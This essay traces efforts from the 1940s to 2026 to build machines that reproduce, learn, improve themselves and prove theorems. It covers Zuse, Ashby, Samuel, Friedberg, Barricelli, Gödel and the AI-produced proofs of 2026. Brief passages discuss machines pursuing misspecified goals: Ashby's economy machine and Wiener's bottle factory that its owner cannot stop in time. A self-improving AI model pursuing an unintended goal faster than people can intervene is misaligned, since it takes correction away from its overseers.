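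Penrose's blocks and Jacobson's cars proved that a machine can reproduce, which many people had doubted. But they are poor evidence for a germ cell, because they could not make new blocks or cars.

### Zuse's assembly line

Zuse returned to the problem in a 1967 article and stated it more carefully. *More Recent Developments*, the next chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes how the article introduced the idea of a *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame is everything outside a self-reproducing system that the system needs in order to work, such as energy, raw materials, tools, prefabricated parts and information. The less a system needs from its frame, the more truly it reproduces itself. By this measure Jacobson's trains hardly reproduce themselves, since their frame includes the track, the points and a supply of finished cars, while Moore's plants would need little more than a beach and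 sunshine.

Zuse accepted a fairly large frame for his own machine, proposing to keep control and information outside the system. He admitted that people might then ask whether the machine was self-reproducing at all, but he thought this was the most practical way to start. He wanted to standardize parts radically so that fewer had to come from outside. In the same article, he conceded that the project seemed absurd given the state of the art.

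Zuse's *Montagestrasse im Rahmen sich selbst reproduzierender Systeme* ("Assembly line within the framework of self-reproducing systems", 1969) included drawings of the line he had in mind, and he signed a final report under the same title in June 1972. He began to build an automatic assembly machine, the SRS72, from standardized modules. It apparently never worked, and he gave it up in 1974 for reasons that Taylor and Dorin could not establish. Even a working SRS72 would only have assembled parts. Zuse would still have had to work out how to make them, which was the question he had started from.

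Zuse said in his 1987 talk that the idea of a self-reproducing factory had met with "complete opposition", though he still expected it to revolutionize production one day. By then he described it as a factory that makes its own essential parts, and he did not mention machines that invent in that passage. According to a profile in Tech Monitor, he was still tinkering in old age with motors and gears for what it called self-regenerating systems. He would not let visitors see his basement workshop.

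## Can a machine outdo its designer? Arguments and tests, 1948–1960

Zuse left it to evolution to turn his workshop's computers into inventors. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, thought the principle behind evolution could work inside a single machine. The designer would supply a source of variety and a test for success, and the machine would try variations until one passed. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018) quotes a 1946 letter in which Turing told Ashby that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" in the way Ashby had described. Turing hoped to make the ACE do this.

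### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

A machine can beat its designer at chess just by applying the designer's own rules faster and with fewer mistakes. In Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), Claude Shannon wrote that a chess-playing computer "might well defeat the program designer", though an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. In a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", Ashby asked the harder question of whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it, which a traditional argument for the existence of God assumes nothing can do.

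According to Roger Conant, who edited a 1981 collection of Ashby's papers, Ashby's answer was that the environment becomes a second designer if the designer lets the machine use information from its own experience. A chess machine that kept whatever had helped it win past games would owe part of its skill to those games.

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) applied the idea to problems that nobody was clever enough to solve, such as how to organize an economy. Ashby noted that a workman could control a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio would raise an IQ of 100 to a million.

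Ashby thought that new ideas were easy to generate. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, about 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. He imagined reading each molecule's left and right turns in collisions as a string of such digits. By his calculation, the equation appears more than a hundred thousand times a second in a cubic centimetre of air, but the false equation cos²x + sin²x = 2 appears just as often. A child who learns some mathematics stops writing down the wrong versions, and so becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby concluded that solving a problem is a matter of selection.

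Critics could reply, much as Lovelace had, that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby compared them to medieval engineers, who must often have said that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. A stoker does little work shoveling coal, but the burning coal drives a whole factory. Selection can likewise happen in two stages. If Ashby decided to telephone Green, one of two plumbers he knew, he made one bit of selection. His secretary then picked out Green's number from 50,000 others, which is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

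Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, on this principle. Its four boxes of components affected one another, and each had a needle. Whenever the needles failed to stay in the centre, the machine changed the conditions in the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until one held the needles steady. Ashby had specified what counted as success but had not foreseen which combinations would achieve it.

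Ashby's article includes a short proof that if the machine settles down permanently, it has met the designer's conditions. This is less than he wanted to establish, because the proof doesn't show that the machine will ever settle down, or how soon. The conditions could also be badly chosen. His example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would stop at the first arrangement that met these conditions, even if it was terrible in other ways.

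### How long the search takes

Consider a lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a thief who tries one setting a second. The time needed depends on what the lock gives away:

| What the thief can detect | Most tries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether all ten dials are right | 10,000,000,000 | about 317 years |
| Whether each pair of dials is right | 500 | about 8 minutes |
| Whether each dial is right | 100 | less than 2 minutes |

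Ashby's example had a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each. Testing whole combinations at one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long, and a device that tested a million in each microsecond would shorten that number by only twelve digits. But if each component could be tested separately, 100,000 tests would be enough, and at one a second they would take little more than a day. In the best case, each test rules out half of the remaining combinations, and about 6,644 tests (log₂(100^1000)) are enough.

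The amplifier is therefore practical only for problems in which partial success can be recognized. Ashby had reasons to think that many problems are of this kind. In nature, small changes usually have small effects, so an aircraft designer can often improve a design step by step. Past experience can rule out large parts of the search. One can also search a model instead of the real thing, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper.

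Ashby hoped that an economy would also divide into partly independent problems, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explored this. His examples of decisions included how much to invest in heavy industry and how much more to pay skilled workers than unskilled ones. The best wage difference presumably depends on how many skilled workers heavy industry needs, so a machine could not get one decision right and then move on to the other.

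Some tests give no guidance until everything is right, as when a single wrong instruction makes a program print nonsense. Others mislead, because the best solution may lie beyond a series of changes that each make things worse. Ashby recognized that chess was difficult partly for this kind of reason, since moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position. Four years after putting a chess-player in the title of a paper, he now thought that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

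### Self-improvement at Dartmouth

In 1955 four American researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of what one of them, John McCarthy, had named "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, listed seven topics, including self-improvement. They wrote only three sentences on it, saying that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things "which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this deserved further study, and that the question could probably be studied abstractly too. They did not describe the schemes. Under other headings, they called trying every possible answer inefficient and suggested that the randomness in creative thinking needed intuition to guide it.

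Ray Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth workshop throughout the summer of 1956 and took notes. Grace Solomonoff uses his notes to reconstruct the workshop in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. The foundation gave about half the money requested, many participants came for a day or less, and the group never agreed on a joint project.

Ashby spoke on 23 July, and the notes record two faults in the homeostat. Its solving time grew exponentially with the number of units. It also had no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning to handle situation A and then situation B, it took as long as before to handle A again. McCarthy thought that the only real problem was how to speed up the search. Ray Solomonoff noted that Ashby felt the same "but has fewer ideas".

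The participants discussed machines that improve themselves. That summer Ray Solomonoff circulated *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), in which he proposed a machine that would learn to make predictions from worked examples and rate its methods by how well they had predicted. He often talked with Marvin Minsky about how such a machine could improve itself. Minsky wanted to study heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, and eventually to find "methods of inventing new ones". A machine that applied such methods to its own heuristics would have a learning loop.

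Solomonoff also saw an obstacle for the machine McCarthy was considering, which would work within one formal system of logic. He thought that anything it learned there about improving programs would probably be useless for trigonometry. A machine might therefore become very good at improving itself in one subject without getting better at improving itself in general.

The workshop did not produce a self-improving program. The best-known program discussed there, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved theorems in logic. Solomonoff's paper did not get into the proceedings of that September's conference on information theory.

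### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM spoke at Dartmouth on 6 August about a program that played checkers (draughts). Ray Solomonoff noted that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". Samuel published his results in 1959 as *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it might reach, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum of terms, such as each side's number of pieces and how freely they could move. Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn.

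One method was rote learning, in which the program stored positions along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If a three-move search later ended at a stored position, the program could use the old score, which in effect extended the search to six moves. With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played better than an average novice but was not an expert.

For the other method, which Samuel called learning by generalization, two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other:

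1. Alpha scores the position in front of it. Suppose the score is +2.
2. It looks ahead and finds that good play by both sides leads to a position it scores at +6, which suggests that +2 was too low.
3. Over many moves, it finds out which terms tend to go with such errors and adjusts their weights.
4. It uses 16 terms at a time and replaces those that prove least useful with others from a reserve list of 22.
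5. If Alpha wins the game, Beta takes over its weights. If Alpha loses too often, it makes a drastic change to its own.

Samuel reported that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. He had supplied the terms, but not their weights or even whether each should count for or against a position. The program learned these from the games, the kind of gain Ashby had predicted. It learned quickly because comparing two scores gave it feedback at almost every move, rather than only once a game from a win or loss.

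Some of the program's gains also helped to produce further ones, because better weights made its look-ahead scores more accurate, and it learned from those scores. But a weighted sum of 38 fixed terms could describe only part of what matters in checkers. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms but had not found a satisfactory way to make it do so. Its learning procedure also stayed the same. Because the program corrected its scores against its own later scores, they could become consistent without becoming accurate, and its play sometimes got worse.

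Beating Samuel was also a fairly undemanding test. The generalizing version was good in the middle of a game but weaker in openings and endings. In 1962 a later version won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player. Grace Solomonoff recounts that in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, beat the program in all four of their correspondence games and drew another game that he played in a hurry.

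### Friedberg's self-written programs

Samuel wrote his program himself, and the machine adjusted some of the numbers in it. Richard Friedberg, also at IBM, tried to get a machine to write the program. He described the experiment in *A Learning Machine*, published in two parts in 1958 and 1959, the second written with Bradford Dunham and James North.

Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer. Its programs had 64 instructions of 14 binary digits each, and every string of 14 digits was a valid instruction, so even a random program would do something. There were 2^(14 × 64), or about 10^270, possible programs. The tasks were elementary, such as copying one binary digit from an input location to an output location.

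The learning procedure kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 places in the program and used one at a time. When the program passed a test, the procedure raised the scores of all the instructions in use. It switched between the candidates according to their scores and occasionally brought in a random new instruction.

This was an attempt to derive partial credit from a pass/fail test. A program that always outputs 0 will copy a random bit correctly about half the time, and each time all 64 of its instructions will get credit, including those that did nothing. A useful instruction gets no credit when its program fails for some other reason.

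The machine learned some very simple tasks, but Minsky calculated in his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that it took about a thousand times as long as expected from pure chance. A learning procedure can be slower than chance because it tends to stay close to the program it already has. Friedberg's procedure usually changed only a little of the program at a time, and most programs close to a bad one are just as bad. Drawing an entirely new program at random at least gets away from the bad region.

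In the second part, Friedberg and his colleagues improved the procedure and sometimes gave the machine useful instructions to start with. By Minsky's account, the machine then did only a little worse than chance. Friedberg's group argued that scoring the instructions must help, because machines that scored them did better than machines that did not. Minsky thought the improvements had instead worked by making the search more random, and he wanted to see a result better than chance before calling it learning. His objection is strong, because a method that does worse than random search has not been shown to make use of experience.

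Friedberg and his colleagues also found that dividing a problem into parts and handling them in order of difficulty helped. This finding suggests that the experiment went badly because the machine lacked guidance, and it gives little reason to think that machines could never write programs. But in 1959 no known machine improved programs even as well as chance did, and a machine would need to do much better than that to redesign itself.

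### Barricelli's evolving numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, let competition determine what counted as success. Working at night on the computer at von Neumann's institute in Princeton, he filled a line of squares with whole numbers that could reproduce. *From Idea to Reality* describes the rules, which he had first tried by hand on graph paper. A 3 copies itself three squares to the right, and a −2 copies itself two squares to the left. The copies of a 3 on square 10 and a −2 on square 15 would therefore collide on square 13. Such a collision produced a different number, a mutation.

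These numbers had heredity, variation and competition, but Barricelli wrote that however many mutations occurred, they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number at a particular position nearby. Groups of numbers formed that could reproduce only together, and he called them symbioorganisms. Over thousands of generations, one dominant kind followed another. Some could repair damage, some exchanged material with others, and some were parasites. Barricelli made successful kinds from different stages compete and concluded from the results that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

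He ran new experiments on an IBM 704 in New York in 1959 and 1960 to find out whether the symbioorganisms could learn a task. If two of them tried to copy numbers into the same square, they played Tac Tix, a game in which players take turns removing counters from a grid, and the winner got the square. A fixed rule turned sixteen of a symbioorganism's numbers into a strategy for the game.

In several runs in 1960, the share of symbioorganisms that played Tac Tix with any skill went up. In other runs it did not, and in at least one a parasite evolved and stopped its host from improving further. The symbioorganisms were under pressure to survive, and playing well was only one way to do it. The parasite was a small example of the undesirable characteristics that Edward Moore had worried machines might evolve.

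Barricelli thought the experiments mattered more for biology than for practical use. They showed that a selection loop run on a computer could produce some skill without anyone designing the strategies. But they also showed why Zuse could not rely on evolution alone to produce inventors. Barricelli had to choose the game and write the rule that turned numbers into moves, and even then the improvement was small and unreliable. The media theorist Alexander Galloway, cited in *From Idea to Reality*, later argued that a fixed game limited how far the symbioorganisms could evolve.

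### Wiener and Samuel in Science

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, took Samuel's program as evidence for the much broader claim that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Science, May 1960). He wanted readers to reject the common view that machines cannot be original, because people had used it to dismiss Butler's warnings.

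Wiener called a machine original if it did things its designer had not foreseen and formed a policy its designer had not given it. He wrote that the checkers program could defeat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The program chose from a rigid list of factors, but he thought its tactics, and even the detailed weights it gave the factors, were original.

Wiener also described several levels of learning. A machine at the lowest level plays by fixed weights, and one at the next level studies past games and changes the weights. A machine at a higher level might also judge how relevant past games still are, since the style of play can change. Wiener saw no definite limit to the level machines could reach, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time. He did not say that a machine would advance faster as it reached higher levels.

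Wiener worried more about speed. People might be able to understand everything a machine did, but only long afterward. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realized he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want. His warning also applies to Ashby's proposed machine for fixing the economy.

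Samuel replied in Science that September with what he called a refutation. He wrote that a machine was not a genie and that, except when it malfunctioned, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or were derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel held that a machine would be original only if it had a will of its own, and that beating its programmer at checkers did not show that it had one.

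Both men could therefore accept the same facts about the program. Samuel had not known the best weights, so in an ordinary sense he could not have put them into the program. But he had put in the procedure that found them, and he counted anything that followed from it as his own contribution. By that standard, a teacher who showed a student how to do research would deserve credit for the student's discoveries. Samuel could answer that the student has a will and the program does not, but that would make the argument about wills, on which the checkers games have no bearing.

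Evidence could settle several of the other points. Anyone could check whether the program beat its author, whether he could have written down its final weights beforehand, and whether people could follow a machine's work quickly enough to stop it. Experiments could also show whether a program that changed its own rules for learning would keep improving, though neither man had an example. But no game could show whether a machine's goals were its own. Samuel wrote that anyone who thought they were had to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion too.

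In his reply, Samuel conceded that he could imagine programs that changed the rules by which they formed their intentions, and then changed how they changed those rules. He could also imagine a machine that designed and built another with greater abilities. He insisted only that somebody would first have to tell the machine how to proceed. If so, machines could go on designing better machines without any of them being original in Samuel's sense.

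Samuel also allowed a possible exception for neural nets, networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. He thought their behaviour would be unpredictable, and so potentially dangerous, because nobody would know their internal connections. But the largest nets anyone could build in 1960 were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he did not consider them a threat.

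## Predictions of machine mathematics, 1955–1960

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about how much a checkers program had contributed to its own play. Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because anyone can check a new proof that a machine produces, whoever deserves the credit.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact notation. Each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Principia Mathematica* bases its logic on five axioms, one of which is "(p or p) implies p", where p can be any statement. Three lines lead from this axiom to one of the book's first theorems:

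1. (p or p) implies p. This is the axiom.
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. This is the axiom with "not-p" in place of "p".
3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. The book defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", so "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p".

The theorem says that a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. A machine can check the proof by comparing strings of symbols, without using the meaning of "not". Finding the proof is harder because it requires choosing the right axiom and the right substitution. Trying every string of symbols works in principle, but the number of strings grows so quickly with their length that the search soon takes longer than anyone could wait.

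### Gödel's letter

In March 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann, who had cancer, and asked how much of this search a machine could avoid. Logicians already knew that no machine can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof at all. If the proof must have a given length, though, a machine can always find out by trying everything, and the only question is how long it takes. Gödel defined

φ(n) = the most steps that a machine needs, for any formula F, to decide whether F has a proof n symbols long,

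and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine. He could show only that it grows at least in proportion to *n*.

Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew no faster than *n* or *n*², the consequences would be of the greatest importance. If φ(n) were exactly *n*², a computer taking a billion steps a second could settle whether a formula has a proof of ten million symbols in 10^14 steps, or a little over a day. A mathematician with a yes-or-no question could give it first the statement and then its negation. If neither had a proof of that length, there would be no point in thinking further about the question. People would still have to choose the axioms, but machines could do the rest of the reasoning.

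Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. Nobody had an argument against it, and mathematicians had shortened other searches just as drastically. He also asked how quickly a machine could test whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

Von Neumann died in February 1957, and no reply to Gödel's letter is known. *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014) reports that von Neumann had himself raised a similar question in a 1949 letter, asking about the complexity of a known procedure for deciding statements in elementary algebra and geometry. Gödel's letter came to light only around 1989, so it did not influence the people who had meanwhile arrived at the same problem in a different way.

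In the P versus NP problem, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than going through all the possible groups.

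Deciding whether a formula has a proof of length *n* is also a problem in NP, and it is one of the hardest, since a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. So φ(n) is bounded by some fixed power of *n* if and only if P equals NP. Gödel hoped for a small power, because a machine that needed *n*^100 steps would be useless in practice.

The problem was still open in early December 2026, and Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. But AI systems had just changed what people knew about it. Since 1999, many results had rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas built from clauses of three variables each. It holds that any method for deciding whether such a formula with *n* variables can be made true takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)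 describes OpenAI's proof in October that the hypothesis is false. The new method has an exponent of roughly n × log log n / √(log n) instead of cn.

That fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor, it is still about two-thirds when the formula has 2^100 variables, more than any computer could store. The method beats exhaustive search for large enough formulas but still takes far more than *n*² steps.

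In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP itself at 97% before the October result, 95% after it, and 96% after the November proofs. The shortcut Gödel hoped for therefore most likely doesn't exist.

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted a program that would find proofs the way mathematicians do. *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND report of June 1956, contrasts the program's heuristics with the systematic procedures that computers normally followed. Simon had first tried out the program in January 1956 by giving his family and some students each a card with one part of the program on it and having them carry it out together.

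The program, the Logic Theorist, worked mostly backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that could be turned into the target by replacing its letters, as in the three-line proof above. If that failed, it looked for a known statement "A implies B", where B was the target, and tried to prove A. To prove that A implies C, it could also look for a known "A implies B" and then try to prove that B implies C. If an attempt left a new problem, the program added it to a list and tried the same methods on it. These methods did not guarantee a proof, and the program stopped when it ran out of time or storage or had nothing left to try.

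Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and it proved 38. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85 than its inventors had expected. The theorem says that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the three submitted a short article on the results with the program as co-author, and that the Journal of Symbolic Logic was unwilling to publish it. Russell wrote to Simon that he wished he and Whitehead had known a machine could do this work before they wasted ten years doing it by hand.

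This is an early case of a machine producing something both unforeseen and better than what its best-known human predecessors had published. The result was very small, however. Theorem 2.85 has three letters, each either true or false, so a student can verify it by checking eight cases. The theorem was also already known, and the program found its better proof using methods its programmers had supplied.

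### Gelernter's diagrams

Herbert Gelernter of IBM reported in 1959 on a program that proved theorems in school geometry. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved and used a diagram stored as a list of coordinates. Before trying to prove that two angles were equal, it measured them in the diagram and dropped the attempt if they differed. If each step offers 20 things to try and the diagram rules out all but two, the program has to try at most 16 combinations to find a four-step proof, instead of 160,000.

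Writers often credit the program with an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Let AB and AC be the equal sides. The usual schoolbook method is to draw a line from A to the base and compare the two halves. The proof credited to the machine needs no extra line because it compares triangle ABC with itself, read in the order ACB. Side AB equals side AC, side AC equals side AB, and the angle between them is the same. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

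Pappus of Alexandria had published this proof about 1,600 years earlier, though it was new to the people who admired it. Marvin Minsky later recalled that he had found it in 1956 by working through the steps of such a program on paper, before there was a program to run. A simple procedure leads to the proof, even though it may look like a flash of insight. A machine that looks for congruent triangles before drawing new lines has only one triangle to work with.

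### Wang's objection

The logician Hao Wang spent the summer of 1958 writing logic programs for an IBM 704. His first program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes. Most of that time went to reading the input and printing the results, and the proofs took less than three minutes. The Logic Theorist had failed on 14 theorems from one chapter.

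Wang used methods that logicians had worked out around 1930. In effect, his program worked out what would make a theorem false. For "(p implies not-p) implies not-p" to be false, "p implies not-p" would have to be true and "not-p" false, so p would have to be true. But if p is true, "p implies not-p" is false, so the theorem cannot be false. Each step removes one "not", "or" or "implies", so the procedure always ends, and it requires no guessing.

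Wang published the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), where he treated the heuristic approach with some scorn. Newell, Shaw and Simon had compared their program with an exhaustive search through all possible proofs, and Wang thought it unfair to choose such a poor algorithm. He wrote that one need not kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken".

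The speed of Wang's program is hard to answer as a criticism of the Logic Theorist's power, but it matters less to what Newell, Shaw and Simon were mainly trying to do. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wanted a theory that would predict how a person performs on a task and explain the processes involved. People don't prove theorems the way Wang's program did, so its speed was no evidence against a theory of how people prove them.

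Wang's advantage also shrank as the mathematics got harder. In the part of logic that deals with "all" and "some", no procedure can always tell whether a statement is provable. His program still proved about 85% of more than 150 theorems from that part of *Principia*, but these are elementary too. Important theorems can have proofs thousands of steps long, which leaves a systematic method with too many possibilities to search, the same problem the heuristics were meant to avoid.

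A less famous program of Wang's is directly relevant to invention because it generated its own statements and kept those that were true and not trivial. In an hour it formed about 14,000 statements and kept about 1,000. Wang was disappointed because most of those it kept were dull. His rules for recognizing triviality were too crude to exclude them.

Wang expected machines to prove difficult new theorems in the not too remote future, but gave no date. He thought an easier job should come first, using machines to help put known proofs into formal notation. That might lead to mechanical checks of new results, much like debugging a program.

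### Four forecasts for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the text was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*), would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

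Herbert Simon and Allen Newell argued that computers had so far handled only problems with a clear structure and a known method, while people mostly face problems with neither. They said that people coped with such problems by using heuristics, and that the Logic Theorist had shown that a computer could use them too. They claimed that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems such machines could handle would grow until it matched the range of the human mind.

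A *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The advice suits predictions without a deadline better than those of Simon and Newell, which could be checked by 1967. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a more serious objection in a 1965 RAND report attacking the forecasts. He argued that early success on easy problems need not be a first step towards solving hard ones, any more than climbing a tree is progress towards the moon.

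None of the four came true on time.

| Forecast | When it came true | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | Very fast search, about 200 million positions a second, with scoring rules that people had tuned |
| Important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one | A general search for algebraic proofs, and later language models |
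| Music of aesthetic value | Arguably the 1980s or 1990s, with David Cope's programs | Recombining patterns from composers' scores |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Not yet | None |

When the prediction about the theorem came true depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, settling a problem more than a century old. They planned the proof themselves and needed a computer to work through nearly 2,000 configurations. William McCune's program EQP is a stronger candidate because it found the argument itself. In October 1996, after about eight days of searching, it proved that three equations Herbert Robbins had written down in the 1930s are enough to define Boolean algebra, which good mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. However, few people outside the field would call the theorem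 important.

### The theorems of 2026

A clear example of the predicted machine mathematics came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial maps have an inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem and that the model worked on it during the World Cup final.

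In October OpenAI released more than 370 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The proof is a clear example of a machine finding a method people had not yet reached, which Ada Lovelace had denied the Analytical Engine could do.

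On 20 November, Alpöge released the most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs precisely enough for a computer to check, rather than as an ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to the digest of reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

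The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day to check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains why the maintainers of Lean's shared library of mathematics have full confidence in it. Experts had already examined the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that in a separate check, a second, independently written program found no errors in 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. The results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

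Wang's debugging of mathematics had been fully achieved, and only one part of it needed human judgement. Someone who understands number theory has to confirm that the formal statement matches what Riemann meant, because a machine can't do that by comparing symbols.

People also contributed to finding the proof. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a partial result. Alpöge supplied direction for the full proof. By his own account, he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Claude then "far outpaced" him, often in areas of mathematics that he did not know well, and he released the proof before he had mastered it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) guessed that Alpöge's success came partly from skill in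 guiding AI and partly from access to better models and more computing power, but did not know how much each contributed.

Expert guidance was less important in other cases. Torres summarizes a Quanta Magazine account in which most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Guidance was also less important for the minimum-spanning-tree algorithm of 23 November, whose human authors described the division of labour themselves. The problem is to connect a set of towns at the lowest total cost, given the cost of a cable between each pair that can be joined. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solve it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices.

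Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson explains that the best earlier one without random choices was slower only by a factor that grows more slowly than almost any function mathematicians use. For any network that could exist, this factor is at most about 4, so the gain is theoretical. Khanna and his colleagues write that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

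In all these cases people had chosen the question, often long before. If "discover" in Simon and Newell's forecast means noticing that a statement is worth proving, the forecast remains partly unmet. Wang's program had been weakest at this. People also still have to understand the results. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

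### A wrong date and a right possibility

Simon and Newell were right that machines could do important mathematics, but their theorem forecast came true 29 years late on a generous reading and 59 years late on a strict one. Critics who doubted that ten years would be enough were also right, but those who thought machines could never do important mathematics were wrong, whether they cited Gödel's theorem or argued that a machine originates nothing.

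A forecast can also come true for reasons other than those behind it. The Logic Theorist's successes were evidence that heuristics could shorten a search, but they were almost no evidence of how much harder an important theorem would be. When every added step multiplies the possibilities, as with Ashby's thousand components, a faster computer barely helps. Choosing more carefully which steps to try helps far more, as it did with Gelernter's diagram.

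Simon and Newell were therefore right to care more about judgement than speed, but wrong to think that programmers could soon write enough of that judgement down. The models of 2026 acquired their judgement by training on a vast amount of human writing and on the results of their own attempts. For checking, mathematicians rely on exact procedures of the kind Wang preferred.

Gödel's letter contains no dated forecast, and the events of 2026 neither confirm nor refute his suggestion about φ(n). A fast method for every formula would have been enough to replace the mathematician's reasoning, but it was not necessary, because a machine can outdo people by being better at proving the theorems they care about. If P does not equal NP, some short proofs will remain out of reach for any machine, but people have no known way around that limit either.

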